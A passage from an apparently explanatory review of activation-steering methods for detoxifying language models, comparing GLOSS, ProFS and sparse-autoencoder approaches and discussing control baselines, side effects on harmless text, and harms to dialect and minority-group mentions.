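| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.427 (9.7) | 0.296 (11.6) | 0.245 (11.2) | 0.305 (12.5) | 0.413 (12.6) |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.469 (9.7) | 0.227 (10.8) | 0.214 (10.1) | 0.248 (10.4) | 0.473 (10.3) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.424 (15.8) | 0.231 (18.8) | 0.228 (17.4) | 0.267 (17.7) | 0.414 (17.6) |

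GLOSS had lower toxicity and perplexity than ProFS on all four models, but the toxicity difference ranged from 0.064 on Qwen3-8B to only 0.003 on Gemma. Without the ranking, GLOSS left more toxicity than ProFS on three of the four models, so most of its advantage seems to come from the word list rather than from combining layers.

Self-Examination, in which a model checks its own output for harm, did about as well without changing the weights. It lowered Qwen3-8B's toxicity score to 0.243 with almost no change in perplexity.

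### Swearing versus hostility

GLOSS uses an external list of offensive words to judge which directions are toxic, but the list favours explicit swearing. A direction that represented polite contempt might have "inferior", "unworthy" and "primitive" among its nearest words. None of these is a swear word, so the direction could score zero, and GLOSS would then discard it. A direction that mixed swearing with casual language would score well, because swear words would still be its nearest words.

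The researchers note that another measure, such as a toxicity classifier or an indicator of implicit bias, could replace the list. A classifier scores whole texts, so someone would have to steer the model with each candidate and run the classifier on the output. That takes more computation but could detect hostility that no single word expresses.

In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) also started from offensive words but did not use matched pairs. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that express each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. They fed in a sequence of profane and derogatory terms, noted which directions responded most strongly or most often, and discarded irrelevant ones by hand.

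They also tried to limit side effects by steering only when necessary. One version steered a whole text if any of its tokens activated a toxic direction, and another steered only the tokens that did. Texts that activate none of these directions stay unchanged, which protects most harmless writing. But a friendly remark with a swear word could still trigger steering, and a polite insult might not.

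In GPT-2 Small, steering every token reduced toxicity more than either conditional version, but at higher strengths it made almost all of the output incoherent. The conditional versions kept more of the text at least partly fluent. In Gemma-2-2B, steering only the relevant tokens at layer 20 worked best, and fluency hardly changed under any version.

Both models' scores on standard knowledge and reasoning tests remained stable, even when GPT-2's text became incoherent. In these tests, a model mostly chooses among given answers, so a stable score does not show that it still writes as well as before.

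### When a vector passes the wrong test

A vector can appear to work perfectly if researchers test it only where its side effect helps. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* describes a vector meant to improve reasoning about contradictions that mainly captured a preference for one answer. Before steering, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct almost never answered "contradiction". Steering it only on questions where that was the correct answer raised its accuracy on them to 100%.

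On 500 questions where the correct answer was "entailment", applying the vector lowered the model's accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, with 298 answers changed to "contradiction". Steering only the answer word was enough to produce the original improvement, while steering only the reasoning before it had no effect. On three other sets of questions, raising the output score of the favoured answer gave the same accuracy as steering.

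The paper proposes three corrections: balancing correct and incorrect answers by label, removing the output directions of the label words from the vector, and swapping the labels in the training examples. It gives no results for any of them, so it is unknown whether they would isolate better reasoning.

Researchers could adapt the same check to toxicity by directly lowering the output scores of listed swear words and comparing the result with steering. If both methods reduced swearing equally and neither reduced polite hostility, the direction would be acting as a word filter. They could also remove the output directions of those swear words from the toxicity direction and test whether the remainder still made text less hostile. The published comparisons for ProFS and GLOSS include several other detoxification methods but not a penalty on swear words.

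### Comparing with other directions

A finished direction should reduce toxicity more than an arbitrary change of the same size. To test this, steering can be compared with adding a random vector of the same length, and projection with removing the same number of random dimensions. GLOSS reduced toxicity more than removing random directions did, which changed toxicity by no more than 0.014 in any of the four models and raised perplexity more than GLOSS.

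However, a direction that represented only informality could pass too, because a random direction in an activation space with thousands of dimensions has almost no chance of pointing towards casual language. A stricter comparison would be to steer with a register direction from control pairs, scaled to the same length. If this lowered the toxicity score almost as much as the toxicity direction did, much of the original effect could be due to register. A sentiment direction could be tested in the same way.

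Shuffled labels offer another comparison. In the experiment on contradictions, random vectors had no effect, but a vector computed after shuffling the success and failure labels still flipped the model's answers. Shuffling normally leaves only a small accidental difference between the groups. Scaling this difference to the standard length enlarges it, and it probably lies along the axis on which the activations vary most. In a toxicity dataset, that axis could well be topic or register.

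### Harmless text

Steering adds the same vector to every text, so its side effects should be easiest to see in text with no toxicity to remove. Researchers could have a model continue harmless openings with and without steering, then compare the formality, sentiment and topics of the two sets of continuations.

Wang and colleagues used a version of this test for their word vectors in Llama 3.1 8B. A judge scored how far each vector moved a sentence towards the target word, on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 1.28 for openings that already suggested the target word, 0.66 for those that suggested the source word, and 0.18 for unrelated ones. Perplexity rose by only 0.08 on the unrelated openings, compared with 1.42 for a simpler vector made from word embeddings.

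A toxicity test would need similar groups of openings, including harsh but fair criticism and unrelated subjects. Fair criticism should change little, unlike a related word.

Jorgensen and colleagues provide some evidence on sentiment. Steering GPT-2 small towards "loving" texts made its output more positive, but the model was continuing toxic comments, so the experiment does not show what happens to harmless text. The main experiments for ProFS and GLOSS measure toxicity, general ability and various aspects of text quality, but not changes in formality or sentiment.

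Uppaal and colleagues checked whether ProFS prevents a model from discussing offensive language. They edited Mistral 7B with toxicity pairs and gave it two harmless requests that contained vulgar words, one about the history of a swear word and one about why such words can be harmful. The model answered both. This suggests that the edited model can still discuss offensive language, but two answers with no comparison to the unedited model can't show whether the edit made it more reluctant to do so.

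### Polite hostility

A direction that represents toxicity should reduce contempt, threats and demeaning claims even when they contain no swearing. The test needs prompts that invite such continuations. Human raters should judge the results, because a toxicity classifier may miss hostility that contains no rude words. Reporting separate scores for swearing and for hostility without swearing would keep a large improvement in one from hiding a lack of improvement in the other.

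Uppaal and colleagues asked an edited Mistral 7B how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi network and how to build a fake banking site. The model declined the first request and answered the second with "You can't", but added that the user would probably succeed and then get caught. These examples provide little evidence about a toxicity direction because both prompts were requests for help with wrongdoing rather than for hostile text, and the researchers had edited this version with general preference data instead of toxicity pairs.

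### Dialect and mentions of groups

Detoxification can make a model worse at handling the language of the people it is supposed to protect. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* found that several methods, including PPLM, reduced the quality of a model's text more when the input was in African American English or mentioned minority groups. It attributed this to accidental correlations in toxicity datasets, where such language appears disproportionately in texts labelled toxic. The 2021 study did not test directions computed from matched pairs, but those pairs can contain the same correlations when a biased classifier selects them.

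One way to test for this harm is to compare how steering affects two harmless sentences that differ only in a group mention, such as "My gay neighbour grows tomatoes" and "My neighbour grows tomatoes". If ℓ is the average log-probability per token, the extra loss is

[ℓ(before, without mention) − ℓ(after, without mention)] subtracted from [ℓ(before, with mention) − ℓ(after, with mention)].

Suppose steering lowers ℓ from −3.0 to −3.4 for the first sentence and from −2.8 to −2.9 for the second. The extra loss is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, which makes each token in the first sentence about 26% less likely, on top of the general loss of fluency. A consistent extra loss, averaged over many sentences and groups, would show that the direction penalises the mention itself.

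The same calculation works for dialect, with pairs of harmless messages that say the same thing in African American English and standard English. Speakers of the dialect should write or check these messages, since a rewriting model could introduce stereotypes or change the tone.

Researchers should combine the likelihood test with a test of generated text, because a model might assign a reasonable probability to a sentence about a gay neighbour and still rarely generate one. They could count, before and after steering, how often the model's continuations mention the group or keep the dialect. ProFS's published evaluation includes neither test. Its toxicity scores and seven ability tests could remain good even if the edited model had become worse at writing about minority groups.
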